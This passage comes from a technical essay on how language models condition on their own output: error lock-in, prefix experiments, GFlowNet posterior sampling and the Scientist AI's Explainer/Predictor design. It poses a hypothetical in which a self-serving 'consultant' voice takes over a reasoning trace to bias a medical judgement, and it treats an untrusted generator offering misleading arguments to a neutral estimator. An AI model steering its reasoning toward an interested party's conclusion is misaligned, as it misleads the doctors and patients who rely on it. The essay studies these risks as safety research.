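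The word "wait" is therefore a poor sign of self-correction, since by itself it did not change the model's course. These results also fit Ortega and colleagues' argument that a word the model receives should be treated differently from the same word when the model produces it. Jeon and colleagues suggest that the model treats a short phrase inside its own trace as part of its ongoing reasoning, and a user's message as an instruction to revise that reasoning.

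### Errors carried from one turn to the next

*How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball* (Muru Zhang and colleagues, 2023) described models that gave a wrong answer and then supported it with false claims. The same models could identify many of those claims as false when asked about them separately.

The running-total experiment by Sinha and colleagues measured a simpler version of this effect. The prompt contained a dictionary of 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. If the total so far is 57 and the next word is "doubt", whose number is −64, the right reply is −7. If the researchers have changed the previous reply from 57 to 60, the right reply is −4, because they score only the new addition.

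The models did not need to plan or use outside knowledge, and all but the smallest were almost perfect on the first turn. But when answering directly, Qwen3-32B, the best of the models with up to 32 billion parameters, had less than a 50 percent chance of completing 15 turns without a mistake. At a constant 99 percent accuracy per turn, that chance would not have fallen below 50 percent until turn 69.

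Part of this decline came from the longer context, which made the task harder even without errors. Larger models performed better with a long context but not with a history full of errors. The researchers suggest that larger models are better at continuing any pattern in the context, including mistakes.

One of several remedies tested was to show Gemma3-12B only its most recent turns. This improved its accuracy, and a shorter window worked better than a longer one. It works because the next turn needs nothing from the past except the latest total. In a medical case, later steps usually depend on more than the latest result.

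Asking models to check their previous total on every turn worked less well. The Gemma3 models, prompted to reason step by step, did better at first, but the checks filled their context windows sooner and their accuracy then collapsed. The Qwen3 reasoning models performed about the same as before, and they sometimes made arithmetic mistakes during the checks.

Prompting the Gemma3 models to write out their steps didn't remove the effect either, although the Qwen3 models' reasoning did. The two groups were trained differently, but the software also deleted the Qwen3 models' old reasoning between turns, while the researchers had to leave the Gemma3 models' old reasoning in place. Without it, their history contained only bare answers, and they stopped reasoning even though the prompt still told them to. The experiment therefore can't show whether the training or the deletion protected the Qwen3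 models.

Sinha and colleagues also read annotated records of agents failing at more realistic tasks. They judged that something like self-conditioning had occurred in about 20 percent of failures on a benchmark of general assistant tasks, 33 percent in online shopping and 48 percent in a simulated household. They acknowledge that judging whether a step in such tasks is correct is partly subjective.

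### A count that never recovers

*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) followed up on this work with an even easier task. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a list of 400 records and began each reply with the number of records so far. It made no counting errors in 8,000 replies across 20 runs. When a block of irrelevant text came before every record, it lost count in all 20 runs.

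In another experiment, Serval added 10 to the count in one of the model's earlier replies. In all 20 runs, the count was still 10 too high at least 16 records later. When a reminder of the true count came before every message, all 20 runs returned to the right number within two steps.

A single reminder was less reliable. Serval gave one after the first mistake while the irrelevant text continued. Of the 15 runs that made a mistake, five never recovered, four recovered but later lost count again, and four stayed correct to the end. The other two recovered only briefly or had too few steps left to judge. The model's earlier replies often influenced it more than the one correct statement did.

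Adding one to the previous number is a sensible way to count, so the persistent error doesn't necessarily mean that the model reasoned badly. Of the four things a sampled sentence can be, the model took its last reply to be a correctly computed result, which is harmless only if it is correct. Serval also found that the model became worse at recognizing repeated records late in a run, even when it had made no earlier mistakes, which self-conditioning doesn't seem to explain. This comparison rests on only five late errors on each of two computers.

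### What reasoning afresh protects against

A model that reasons through each turn afresh can rely less on what it wrote before, which may be why the Qwen3 reasoning models could ignore a history of wrong answers. A stateless predictor has no such history.

The protection doesn't extend to the trace the model is currently writing. When Liao and colleagues put a wrong number into the opening of the reasoning of Qwen3-8B, a model from the same family, its accuracy fell by 34 points. The two tasks differ greatly in difficulty, so the comparison is loose. But it agrees with Jeon and colleagues' finding that the boundary between turns matters, and with the contextual drag that Cheng and colleagues found when reasoning models were given a wrong draft.

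Long traces can still be reliable when each step is a simple computation. Sinha and colleagues gave models many words, each standing for a number, and asked for the total in one reply. GPT-5 could add 2,176 numbers with at least 80 percent accuracy. If its errors were independent and it never corrected them, that would mean about one error in 10,000 additions. Lock-in is therefore a greater concern where a step can seem plausible but be wrong.

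Stronger models also seem to recover better from early errors. Qwen3-235B-A22B was unaffected by the bad first steps in Liao and colleagues' experiment, and GPT-5's score fell by only one point with a wrong draft in Cheng and colleagues' experiment. Training models starting from wrong openings might strengthen this resistance.

None of these experiments measures the form of lock-in that matters most for the hospital, in which the model gives a reasonable opening too much weight. Opening with timing or with viruses is not a mistake the model could later correct, but it might return 0.80 after one and 0.12 after the other. To measure this, researchers would have to compare the probabilities a model reports after different reasonable openings, on questions whose answers are uncertain.

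### Speakers inside a trace

The prefix experiments can't show character takeover, because a wrong number in an algebra problem has no aims.

*Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought* (2026) examined traces by DeepSeek R1 and QwQ-32B for conversational behavior, social and emotional roles, and differences between the implied speakers. The personalities and expertise in these traces were much more varied than in traces by models without reasoning training. The paper proposes that reinforcement learning rewards conversational exchanges because they help the models solve problems.

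This supports part of the worry about characters. Training for correct answers evidently doesn't remove simulated speakers from a trace, and may even encourage them. But the paper describes several voices that challenge one another, and in a takeover one voice has to prevail. If a critic keeps interrupting, the consultant who wants to defend the hospital could have a harder time controlling the trace. The voices are also the researchers' description of the text, and a passage can sound like a skeptical expert even if nothing in the network pursues a skeptic's goals.

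*DialogueReason* (2025) suggests that we could attribute the word "wait" in an ordinary trace to a "reflection agent". This interpretation is based on Marvin Minsky's picture of the mind as a society of simple agents. The paper offers no evidence that such an agent persists from one "wait" to the next.

Neither paper shows a stable speaker with aims arising inside a reasoning trace, nor do the experiments on openings and errors. Character takeover within a single trace is still a hypothesis, though the way text prediction works and the presence of distinct voices in traces support it.

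The prefix method could test this directly. Researchers would add one sentence typical of the defensive consultant to the opening of a trace, with no new information about the patient. They would then check whether later sentences sounded more like him, whether the predictor gave a lower probability that the drug was to blame, and whether the same opening shifted answers about other cases in the hospital's favor. If all three happened, a persistent mistake about rashes would be hard to defend as the explanation.

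## Building an explanation piece by piece with generative flow networks

An unlucky opening does less harm overall if a system writes each opening, and each way of finishing it, only as often as the evidence warrants. Generative flow networks (GFlowNets) are trained to do this, unlike systems trained by reinforcement learning on final answers. A GFlowNet learns to build objects step by step so that it produces each finished object with probability proportional to a given score. If the objects are explanations and the score is an explanation's posterior weight, the network samples from the posterior, even though each step depends on the network's own earlier choices.

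*Flow Network based Generative Models for Non-Iterative Diverse Candidate Generation* (2021) introduced the method for problems such as designing molecules, where chemists want many different candidates that score well. On a small test grid, the network's samples matched the target distribution almost perfectly. A standard reinforcement learning algorithm found one high-scoring region and put all its probability there.

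### A worked example

Suppose an explanation of the patient's rash consists of two of these three statements: she is allergic to the drug (A), the dose was too high (B), and she has a virus (C). Each pair's score is its prior probability times the probability of the notes given that pair, scaled to make round numbers. AB scores 6, AC scores 3 and BC scores 1, so their posterior probabilities are 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

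The system starts with an empty draft and adds two statements, one at a time. Each draft, whether empty, partial or finished, is a state. The forward policy $P_F(s' \mid s)$ gives the probability of moving from state $s$ to state $s'$. The backward policy $P_B(s \mid s')$ gives the probability that state $s'$ came from state $s$. If the backward policy is uniform, either statement in a finished pair is equally likely to have been added first. The reward $R(x)$ is the score of a finished draft $x$.

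We can picture the scores as water. Ten liters enter at the empty draft, and 6 leave through AB, 3 through AC and 1 through BC. The amount that passes through a state is its flow. Under the uniform backward policy, each pair must receive half of its water through each of its two statements.

| First statement | Flow to AB | Flow to AC | Flow to BC | Total flow | Probability of first pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
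| A | 3 | 1.5 | – | 4.5 | 0.45 |
| B | 3 | – | 0.5 | 3.5 | 0.35 |
| C | – | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 | 0.20 |

The forward policy chooses each step with probability proportional to its flow. After picking A, it adds B with probability $3/4.5 = 2/3$. It adds A with probability 6/7 after B and 3/4 after C. The pair AB therefore appears with probability $0.45 \times \tfrac23 + 0.35 \times \tfrac67 = 0.6$, and the same calculation gives 0.3 for AC and 0.1 for BC.

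In a realistic problem there are far too many states for such a table. Whitammer, Bengio and colleagues (2022), in *Trajectory balance*, gave a condition that training can check on one run at a time. For a trajectory that goes from the empty state $s_0$ through $s_1, s_2, \dots$ to a finished object $s_n = x$, it is

$$Z \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1}) = R(x) \prod_{t=1}^{n} P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t),$$

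where $Z$ is the total flow, which the network learns along with the forward policy. When the system picks A and then B, the left side is $10 \times 0.45 \times \tfrac23$ and the right side is $6 \times \tfrac12$, so both equal 3. The training loss is the squared logarithm of the ratio between the two sides:

$$\mathcal{L}(\tau) = \left( \ln \frac{Z \prod_t P_F(s_t \mid s_{t-1})}{R(x) \prod_t P_B(s_{t-1} \mid s_t)} \right)^2.$$

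If this loss is zero on every trajectory, the network produces each $x$ with the correct probability, $R(x)/Z$. This follows from summing both sides of the balance condition over all the trajectories that end in $x$. The right side becomes $R(x)$, because the backward probabilities of all the ways to take $x$ apart sum to 1. The left side becomes $Z$ times the probability that the network produces $x$, and dividing both sides by $Z$ gives the result.

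### How an early error survives

Now distort the first pick, so that the system starts with A, B and C with probabilities 0.60, 0.25 and 0.15, and leave the second step as it was. The pair BC then appears with probability

$$0.25 \times \tfrac17 + 0.15 \times \tfrac14 \approx 0.073$$

instead of 0.10, so it has lost more than a quarter of its share. AB hardly changes, rising from 0.60 to 0.61, because the extra runs that start with A make up for the missing runs that start with B. Nothing makes up for BC's loss, since it can only start with B or C and the system now picks both too rarely.

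A different second step could have corrected for the distorted first pick. If the system added C after B with probability 1/5 instead of 1/7, and B after C with probability 1/3 instead of 1/4, the pairs would again appear with probabilities 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The distorted first pick and this new second step together satisfy trajectory balance with another backward policy, under which AB and AC start with A two-thirds of the time. The distorted first pick is therefore an error only in combination with the original second step. Some GFlowNets learn the backward policy too and could converge to this solution, but if developers hold the backward policy fixed, only one forward policy is correct.

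### Whether this is self-conditioning

A GFlowNet samples a statement, adds it to its draft, and chooses the next statement based on that draft, which meets the definition of self-conditioning. *GFlowNet Foundations* (2021) compares the process to sampling a sequence of states in a recurrent neural network, which feeds each state into the next step. A single run can also lock in its early choices, because no step removes a statement. After picking A, for example, the system can never finish with BC.

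At zero loss, however, none of this distorts the distribution of finished explanations. Picking A and then B produces the same explanation as picking B and then A, so anything the system infers from the pair does not depend on the order. The system also draws each hypothesis in proportion to its posterior probability, which is one of the conditions under which self-conditioning is harmless. It still has to average over many explanations before it reports a probability.

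Order-independence helps much less when the objects are texts. A system that writes from left to right and never revises can produce each text in only one way, so the states form a tree and the backward policy always assigns probability 1. "The timing fits, but a virus is possible" and "A virus is possible, but the timing fits" are different objects with separate scores. Trajectory balance doesn't require the two scores to be equal, or the conclusions drawn from the two texts to agree. To benefit from order-independence, a system has to build something like a set of statements.

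So a GFlowNet does condition on its own samples, but this is harmless if the network is trained accurately. For text, that means it has learned the right distribution.

### When the loss is not zero

In *Towards Understanding the Training of GFlowNets*, Hu, Chen and colleagues (2026) proved an upper bound on the error in the distribution of finished objects that grows with the square root of the expected loss. Halving this bound requires cutting the expected loss to a quarter. Their results on how fast training converges assume that it adequately covers the space of trajectories.

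Coverage is the weak point, because developers see the loss only on trajectories visited in training. Suppose the network in the example never produces BC. It picks A, B or C first with probabilities 1/2, 1/3 and 1/6, always adds A after B or C, and its learned value of $Z$ is 9. Its loss is zero on all four trajectories it samples. But AB and AC appear with probabilities 0.67 and 0.33, and both contain the allergy. The system would therefore give the drug allergy a probability of 1, when the posterior probability is 0.9.

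Real networks give every object some probability, but it may be so small that training never reaches the object. *Mixture of GFlowNets* (2026) describes how the balance conditions can then fail badly on undiscovered high-scoring regions, called modes, while the measured loss appears to have converged. The expected number of runs needed to find such a mode grows exponentially with the number of improbable steps leading to it. The paper's method trains several networks that should miss different modes. According to the paper, starting them from different random values isn't enough, since they may still settle on the same modes.

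Experiments confirm that this happens even in simple settings. In *Boosted GFlowNets* (2025), a single network quickly learned the easily reached modes on three artificial landscapes but missed distant modes with high rewards. A second network, trained on what the first had left out, found them. *Loss-Guided Auxiliary Agents for Overcoming Mode Collapse in GFlowNets* (2025) used a line of states, where the only choice is to stop or continue and the high reward is at the far end. A network that learned only from its own runs failed to learn the right distribution in a reasonable time. A network that initially stops with probability ½ at every state would get through 20 states about once in a million runs.

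Training creates a second feedback loop. The network learns from the trajectories it samples, which changes the ones it samples next. *Secrets of GFlowNets' Learning Behavior* (2025) argues that the final solution depends on both which trajectories training encounters and their order. A mode missed in training is missing from every answer, whereas lock-in within a trace affects only one. Resampling won't reveal the missing mode, because all the samples come from the same network.

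The GFlowNet loss can be zero on all trajectories at once, so developers can train on trajectories from almost any source, including random, stored and human-supplied ones. This makes exploration easier, but no one can check every possible explanation.

### Sampling causal diagrams

*Bayesian Structure Learning with Generative Flow Networks* (Deleu, Góis and colleagues, 2022) uses the method to sample diagrams whose arrows show how variables depend on each other, possibly as cause and effect. The network starts each diagram with no arrows and at each step either adds one or stops. A filter rules out any arrow that would close a loop. The reward is the diagram's prior probability times the probability of the data given the diagram, so at zero loss the network samples diagrams from their posterior.

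The $k$ arrows of a diagram can be added in $k!$ different orders, all of which produce the same diagram with the same score. For 17 arrows, there are about 356 trillion orders.

With five variables there are only 29,281 possible diagrams, so Deleu and colleagues could compute the exact posterior and compare the sampler's results with it. They did this for 20 randomly generated networks, with 100 data points each. The sampled probabilities of individual arrows, and of longer paths from one variable to another, correlated strongly with the exact ones. Few other tests in this field compare a sampler directly with the posterior it is supposed to match.

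Deleu and colleagues also tested the method on 5,400 measurements of 11 proteins in human immune cells, some taken after experimenters had intervened on the cells. The exact posterior distinguished the arrows in a reference diagram from other possible arrows with an AUC of 0.816. Even with only 11 variables, the GFlowNet fell well short of that, at 0.700, while an older sampling method reached 0.665. They caution that the method may work less well as the dataset grows.

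*Joint Bayesian Inference of Graphical Structure and Parameters* (2023) extended the approach to sample a diagram's numerical parameters along with its arrows. These problems are still small and well defined, and a formula gives each candidate's score. For an explanation in ordinary language, a model has to provide the score.

### Sampling chains of thought

Hu, Jain and colleagues (2023), in *Amortizing intractable inference in large language models*, let a language model supply the score. They treat the chain of thought $z$ as a hidden variable between a question $x$ and its answer $y$, and reward each chain with the probability that the original model gives to the chain and the correct answer together:

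$$R(z) = p(z \mid x)\, p(y \mid x, z) \;\propto\; p(z \mid x, y).$$

A copy of the model then learns to write each chain with probability proportional to this reward. For a new question, the copy writes several chains without access to the answer, and the original model produces an answer from each.

The target is a posterior over chains given the correct answer. If the hospital's system learns during training that the drug did cause a patient's rash, it should write "positive skin test" in $0.6 \times 0.9 / 0.62 \approx 87$ percent of its chains, up from 60 percent. That is the right weight for explaining a known outcome, but it means the network learns from reasoning fitted to an answer.

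For prediction, the method assumes each question has one correct answer, which the network can learn to anticipate. The patient's notes don't determine the answer, so the same notes would appear in training with "yes" 62 percent of the time and "no" 38 percent. The squared-logarithm loss is smallest when the network matches the average of the log rewards, so the network would write "positive" in 63 percent of its chains instead of 60 percent, and its answers would average 0.64 instead of 0.62. The bias is small, but a coherent model that sampled from its own predictions without this training wouldn't have it.

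Hu and colleagues ran their reasoning experiments on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model from 2021. In one experiment, the model judged whether sentences from film reviews were subjective. It wrote 10 chains for each sentence and took a majority vote over the answers. With 10 labeled examples, this approach reached 71.4 percent accuracy, compared with 64.3 percent for ordinary training on the answers. With 50 examples, ordinary training was slightly better, at 89.7 percent versus 87.7 percent.

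The second experiment involved addition and subtraction with a calculator that could handle only two numbers at a time. The model had 50 worked solutions and 1,000 problems with answers, all using three or four numbers. The table gives accuracy in percent.

| Training method | 3 numbers | 4 numbers | 5 numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training on worked solutions | 72.1 | 19.6 | 12.8 |
| Reward-maximizing reinforcement learning | 30.6 | 13.7 | 5.6 |
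| GFlowNet training | 95.2 | 75.4 | 40.7 |

The reward-maximizing method found chains that the original model scored highly but that contained no valid calculator calls. Hu and colleagues believe that the GFlowNet avoided this by matching the whole distribution of scores, so it didn't concentrate on chains that the model had mistakenly scored highly. It would still sample those chains in proportion to their scores.

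These experiments measured accuracy, so they don't show how good the resulting probabilities were. Hu and colleagues say that their method improves inference but not the model's knowledge, and so doesn't address miscalibration. They also describe exploration as an open problem, and they started the arithmetic training with the worked solutions already in its store of examples. Their formalism allows $z$ to be a set of statements, which would restore order-independence, but they didn't test this.

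### Recent reasoning models

More recent work applies the same mathematics to much larger models, usually with a different score. *FlowRL* (2025) trains language models to match a distribution of rewards instead of maximizing reward, so that they keep several ways of solving a problem. *GFlowRL* (2026) reports that the standard recipe makes training these models noisy and sometimes unstable, because an extra network has to learn the total flow $Z$ from scratch while the language model needs only slight adjustment. *GFlowRL* instead estimates $Z$ from a group of sampled answers. This method did at least as well as FlowRL where FlowRL worked, and also worked in noisier settings where FlowRL had failed to converge.

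*PowerFlow* (2026) also uses a GFlowNet to train a language model to sample from a chosen distribution of answers. All three papers suggest that the technique is practical well beyond models of 6 billion parameters or small diagrams, but keeping several solutions is a weaker goal than sampling from a posterior.

In the skin-test example, a system that sampled each test result in proportion to its expected reward for a correct answer would write "positive" in 62 percent of its chains, while one that maximized reward would write it in all of them. The correct figure is 60 percent. The 62 percent is close only by coincidence, because the reward measures how often an answer is right rather than how probable a test result is, and sampling in proportion to a reward helps a predictor only if it produces the right distribution.

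### The link with reinforcement learning

GFlowNet training is closely related to a form of reinforcement learning that adds a bonus for randomness, measured by entropy. With a coefficient $\lambda$ on the bonus, the system maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \big(r_t + \lambda\, \mathcal{H}(\pi(s_t))\big)\Big],$$

where $r_t$ is the reward for step $t$ and $\mathcal{H}(\pi(s_t))$ is the entropy of the policy's choice in state $s_t$.

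Researchers already knew that GFlowNets and entropy-regularized reinforcement learning coincide when each object can be built in only one way. Otherwise, if the only reward is $\ln R(x)$ at the end, objects that can be built in more orders appear too often. A diagram with three arrows can be built in six orders and one with two arrows in two, so if their scores were equal, the first would appear three times as often as the second. *Generative Flow Networks as Entropy-Regularized RL* (Tiapkin, Morozov and colleagues, 2023) corrects this by adding a reward of $\ln P_B(s \mid s')$ for each step. It proves that if the backward policy is fixed and $\lambda = 1$, the best policy for this problem is exactly the GFlowNet's forward policy.

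They also showed that a policy's shortfall from the best achievable value limits the error in its finished objects. In the example with three pairs, the best value is $\ln 10 \approx 2.303$. The policy with the distorted first pick falls short of this by 0.045, but the resulting error in the pairs, measured by Kullback–Leibler divergence, is only 0.004. The error is smaller because each pair can be built in two orders, which partly cancels it. In text, where there is only one order, the shortfall and the error would be equal.

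The correspondence extends to training algorithms. *Discrete Probabilistic Inference as Control in Multi-path Environments* (2024) applied the correction to problems with six variables that the system could set in any order. Trajectory balance and an older reinforcement learning method called path consistency learning performed similarly, as the theory predicts. *Proximal Policy Optimization for Amortized Discrete Sampling* (2026) used the same equivalence to train samplers with one of the most common reinforcement learning algorithms.

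A posterior sampler and an optimizer can have the same architecture, actions and final rewards, and differ only in the coefficient $\lambda$. If the designers halve $\lambda$ and scale the step rewards to match, the system samples in proportion to the squares of the scores, producing the pairs AB, AC and BC with probabilities 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. As $\lambda$ approaches zero, the probability of AB approaches 1.

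### Whether the sampler is an agent

Although reinforcement learning is the usual way to train agents, the equivalence doesn't show that a GFlowNet is an agent. It does choose actions to maximize a long-run total, but those actions add statements to a draft, and the reward is computed from the finished draft and stored data. Nothing that happens in the hospital afterward changes that reward, so training doesn't favor explanations because of how they affect what doctors do.

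Bengio and colleagues likewise distinguish a reward-maximizing agent, which changes the world to raise its reward, from their system, which lowers its loss only by changing its own parameters. They accept that training in a purely simulated environment might still produce an agent, but they doubt it because the system keeps many hypotheses at once, has no lasting internal state, and answers questions of every kind instead of only looking for actions that reach a goal. They add that asking such a system for plans could bring back the risks, since sampling highly probable plans may resemble maximizing reward.

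*SkillFlow* (2026) proves a version of the same equivalence and uses it to train a system that coordinates AI agents. Its trajectories are sequences of actions that carry out a task, so the same method helps to produce agentic behavior. The equivalence alone therefore doesn't rule out such behavior.

One proposal in the Scientist AI plan falls between these cases. Bengio and colleagues would train a GFlowNet to suggest scientific experiments, rewarding it according to how much each experiment should reveal about competing theories. The reward still comes from a calculation, but the output is something for people to carry out. An experiment could be both informative and dangerous, so they would have another copy of the system screen the suggestions. A GFlowNet's safety depends on what its reward measures and what people do with what it builds.

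### The inference machine in the Scientist AI plan

The 2025 plan separates the world model from the inference machine. The world model samples theories, each a piece of a causal diagram, from an approximate posterior. The inference machine is a second network that learns from data simulated under those theories and answers questions. The plan lists GFlowNets among the methods that could train both.

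Bengio and colleagues emphasize that these training objectives have a single solution, the correct conditional probability, provided the question doesn't assume something impossible. They argue that, with simulated data, only computing power limits the network's accuracy, so more computation should make the answers more trustworthy. This guarantee applies in the limit of increasing computation. For a given amount, it doesn't rule out the earlier case in which the measured loss was zero and BC was missing.

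They acknowledge this, comparing the search for good theories to a visually impaired person trying to find every mountain in the world with only an altimeter. As a partial remedy, they would give the system all existing human theories to evaluate, so that it would not miss one scientists already know. For smaller errors, they suggest estimating how inaccurate the network is and making a guardrail's risk threshold stricter when the estimate is uncertain. That may not help with a missed theory, because the network's errors on the theories it has found don't indicate what others exist.

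The theories' scores are also approximate, because the plan allows the inference machine to estimate the probability of the data under each theory. If the estimate is poor, the world model will sample theories in the wrong proportions, and the inference machine will then train on simulations from them. Bengio and colleagues see an advantage in having the scores depend on the inference machine, since this favors theories that take little computation to use, such as chemistry instead of quantum physics for large molecules. It could also let the two networks reinforce each other's mistakes, much as a system reinforces its own mistakes when it treats its output as evidence.

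Bengio and colleagues' plan allows extra reasoning on hard questions, which they compare to chain of thought, citing a similar method by Hu and colleagues. A GFlowNet would sample short explanations that reduce uncertainty about the answer to a particular question. Unlike the traces of the reasoning models available at the time, these explanations would have to be internally coherent, as measured by the joint probability of their statements.

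If "uncertainty" here means how far an answer is from 0 or 1, the objective would reward overconfidence. In the skin-test example, the direct answer of 0.62 has an entropy of 0.66 nats. Inventing a positive result lowers the entropy to 0.33 nats, and inventing a negative one lowers it to 0.50. The sampler would therefore favor invented results, especially positive ones, although neither provides any information about the patient.

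Bengio and colleagues also use "computational uncertainty" to mean the error that remains because the network has not computed enough. An explanation that reduces this error might move an answer from 0.9 back to 0.62. The plan's phrase, uncertainty "in the predicted probabilities", suggests this second meaning, but the paper contains no equations and doesn't define the score. A working version would need a score that rewards explanations that make the probability more accurate. It would also have to average over those explanations, as the 2026 design does with the statements its Explainer proposes.

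## The Scientist AI's answer: proposed statements, judged and averaged

A language model that writes "a virus did not cause the rash" raises the possibility of a virus and rejects it in the same sentence. The 2026 design of the Scientist AI separates these steps, with an Explainer that chooses which statements to consider and a Predictor that estimates how probable each one is. In their formal paper, Bengio and colleagues call the Explainer "a computational-efficiency device, not an independent source of truth". The system needs the Explainer because no computer can average over every statement that might be relevant to a question.

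### From a question to an average

Suppose the patient also told a nurse that she had taken this antibiotic before. This matters because a drug allergy usually requires an earlier exposure. After contextualization, the notes record only that she made this claim. Under Requirement 4.6 of the formal paper, when a query involves someone's claim, the Explainer must include the truth of that claim among its statements. It therefore proposes "the patient had taken this antibiotic before", and adds "a skin test for this drug would come back positive".

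The Explainer can also propose a structure for the statements, either a chain or a diagram of arrows without loops. The structure determines which conditional probabilities the system multiplies together. Here the structure is a chain in which earlier exposure affects the skin test and the skin test bears on the cause of the rash.

So far the system has not treated either statement as true. The Predictor gives earlier exposure a probability of 0.8, so the software draws "true" with probability 0.8 and "false" otherwise. It adds the drawn value to the context and queries the Predictor about the skin test. The Predictor gives a positive result a probability of 0.7 if the patient had taken the drug before and 0.2 if she hadn't. The software draws a test result in the same way, and the Predictor then gives the probability that the drug caused the rash, which is 0.9 with a positive test and 0.2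 with a negative one.

A language model might give the sentence "she may be misremembering" a low probability because doctors rarely write it. The Predictor's 0.8 should instead measure the chance that she really took the drug.

The system repeats the procedure with new draws and other sets of statements, then returns the average. If $z_1^{(k)}, \dots, z_m^{(k)}$ are the truth values drawn in the $k$th of $K$ chains, the answer is

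$$\frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} Q\big(y \mid x, z_1^{(k)}, \dots, z_m^{(k)}\big).$$

In the example, a positive test comes up with probability $0.8 \times 0.7 + 0.2 \times 0.2 = 0.60$, so the average tends toward the posterior of 0.62. A system that reasoned with a single trace would report 0.9 or 0.2.

With so few statements, the software wouldn't need to sample. Two statements have four combinations of truth values, and seven runs of the network would cover them all with exact weights. With twenty statements, covering every combination would take about 2 million runs, whereas sampling a hundred chains would take 2,100.

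The system can also return the statements with the number. A doctor could then see that the answer is 0.2 or 0.9 depending on the skin test. If both figures had been 0.62, the statement would not have affected the answer. With an ordinary trace, researchers have to delete or alter the text to find out whether it mattered, and the results are often ambiguous.

### Where the loop remains

The second draw depended on the first, so the system still conditions on its own samples. This is the harmless kind of self-conditioning if the Predictor is coherent. If contextualization works, there is also no speaker who could take over.

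Long chains are harder to get right. Twenty statements have about a million combinations of truth values, and few of these will appear in the training records. Late in a chain, the Predictor may have to judge a situation that its own draws created and that is unlike any it has learned from.

The Explainer probably also conditions on its own output. Bengio and colleagues don't specify how it writes, but a network that produces statements in natural language is likely to write them one token at a time. If its first statement is about timing, the next ones may be too, and it might never produce a set that mentions a virus. Lock-in would then affect which topics the system considers.

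In the formal paper's definition, the Explainer proposes a set of statements and the Predictor supplies their truth values. A later version might let the Explainer choose its second statement after seeing the value of the first. With a coherent Predictor, the average would still be right as long as it included every chain. If the system dropped chains that seemed unproductive, as a reasoning model does when it abandons a line of thought, the average could be wrong. For example, dropping the chains with a negative skin test would give an average of 0.9.

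The draws also affect the Predictor during training. Suppose a record shows that a doctor blamed the drug. The Explainer must propose the statement that the drug was in fact to blame. The Predictor estimates how probable that statement is, and how probable the doctor's remark would be if the statement were true and if it were false. Training then adjusts these estimates to make the actual record more probable.

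Bengio and colleagues want this feedback because the Predictor would otherwise get no training on unverified claims. They block it elsewhere by letting no training signal pass back through a prediction that the system has released. They also suggest a construction in which errors in forecasts of the future can't change the Predictor's beliefs about the past.

### Statements whose meaning drifts

The training data are fixed, which limits what this feedback can do, but the data may not determine what a latent statement means. In the original example, the drug causes a fifth of such rashes, and the course described in the notes has probability 0.65 if the drug is to blame and 0.10 if it isn't. If the Predictor learned the statement "the antibiotic caused the rash" with its meaning reversed, it would give the statement a prior of 0.80 and swap the two probabilities for the notes. The overall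 probability of the notes would be 0.21 either way, so these records couldn't reveal the mistake, but the Predictor would answer 0.38 instead of 0.62.

Bengio and colleagues reply that the same words occur in many other places, including paraphrases, translations, measurements and contradictions. A reversed meaning would conflict with some of these. A theory that gave the words a special meaning in one place would also need a longer description, which lowers its prior.

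Yoshua Bengio, LawZero's scientific director, is less certain that this is enough. In a talk about the research program, *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, someone asked Bengio (2025) which part might prove hard, and he named such drift. He has arguments against it but couldn't rule it out completely. He suggested testing whether the statements mean the same thing in the system as in an ordinary language model.

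The danger is greatest where verified facts are scarce. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, Bengio said that most facts about psychology, history and society would reach the system only as people's claims. The system would learn the syntax for facts from verified mathematics and program outputs, then have to apply it to those other subjects. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, could imagine this working well or failing. Bengio expected a failure to appear as low confidence, with answers far from 0 and 1. But a reversed meaning would turn a correct answer of 0.95 into 0.05, which is equally confident.

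Outside critics of the 2025 plan doubted that natural language was precise enough for well-defined queries. The formal paper responds that the Predictor should treat ambiguity as another source of uncertainty. If "harm" has two reasonable readings and an action is harmful under one of them, the estimated risk should rise.

Critics also pointed out that observations alone often can't show which of two things causes the other. Bengio and colleagues accept that some causal models will remain indistinguishable. Fornasiere and colleagues would have the system average over competing theories that fit the past equally well, without seeking an experiment to decide between them. The training data can include other people's experiments, so the system isn't limited to passive observation. But where nobody has done the right experiment, its answers about causes will depend heavily on its prior.

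### An untrusted generator and a neutral estimator

Another criticism of the 2025 plan was that writing explanations conflicts with having an AI that can only return probabilities. In their March 2026 overview, Fornasiere and colleagues answer this by dividing the system into a generator and an estimator. They argue that only the estimator has to be neutral, and that the generator may produce misleading or self-serving arguments because the estimator judges them. They compare this to a court that weighs charges brought by the government.

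They also appeal to the theory of proof systems, in which a limited but trustworthy verifier checks the work of a powerful but untrusted prover. Suppose a prover claims that 391 is not prime because it equals 17 times 23. A verifier that can only multiply can confirm this. If the prover falsely claims that 397 is not prime, any factors it offers will give the wrong product. No false proof can pass this check, whatever the prover's motives. This property is called soundness.

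Suppose the hospital's consultant is an untrusted generator who proposes only statements that might help the hospital, such as "the patient caught a virus that week". The Predictor estimates the probability of this statement, and the system averages over chains in which it is false as well as chains in which it is true. If the Predictor is coherent, the average is still 0.62. In a reasoning trace, however, the consultant could write that the patient had caught a virus and continue from there.

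The protection in this example comes from coherence, which neutrality doesn't guarantee. An estimator could be neutral about every outcome and still give probabilities that contradict each other. The verifier in a proof system rejects false proofs, but an estimator has no equivalent step and returns a number for any statement it receives.

### When the choice of statement changes the answer

Consider another patient, for whom the Predictor's direct answer is 0.5. The Explainer could propose either of two statements.

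| Proposed statement | Probability that it is true | Drug to blame if true | Drug to blame if false | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A skin test would come back positive | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| The patient caught a virus that week | 0.70 | 0.15 | 0.65 | 0.30 |

If the Predictor were coherent, both averages would be 0.5 by the law of total probability, and so would the average over any other statement or chain of statements. The Explainer would add only computation and sampling noise.

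This Predictor is incoherent, so the answer depends on what the Explainer proposes, however many chains are sampled. If the Explainer proposes the skin test in 60 percent of its sets and the virus in the rest, the average tends toward 0.60. If it proposes the skin test in only 10 percent, the average tends toward 0.35. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that in practice the Predictor will never represent an exactly consistent probability distribution, so the Explainer will have some influence of this kind.

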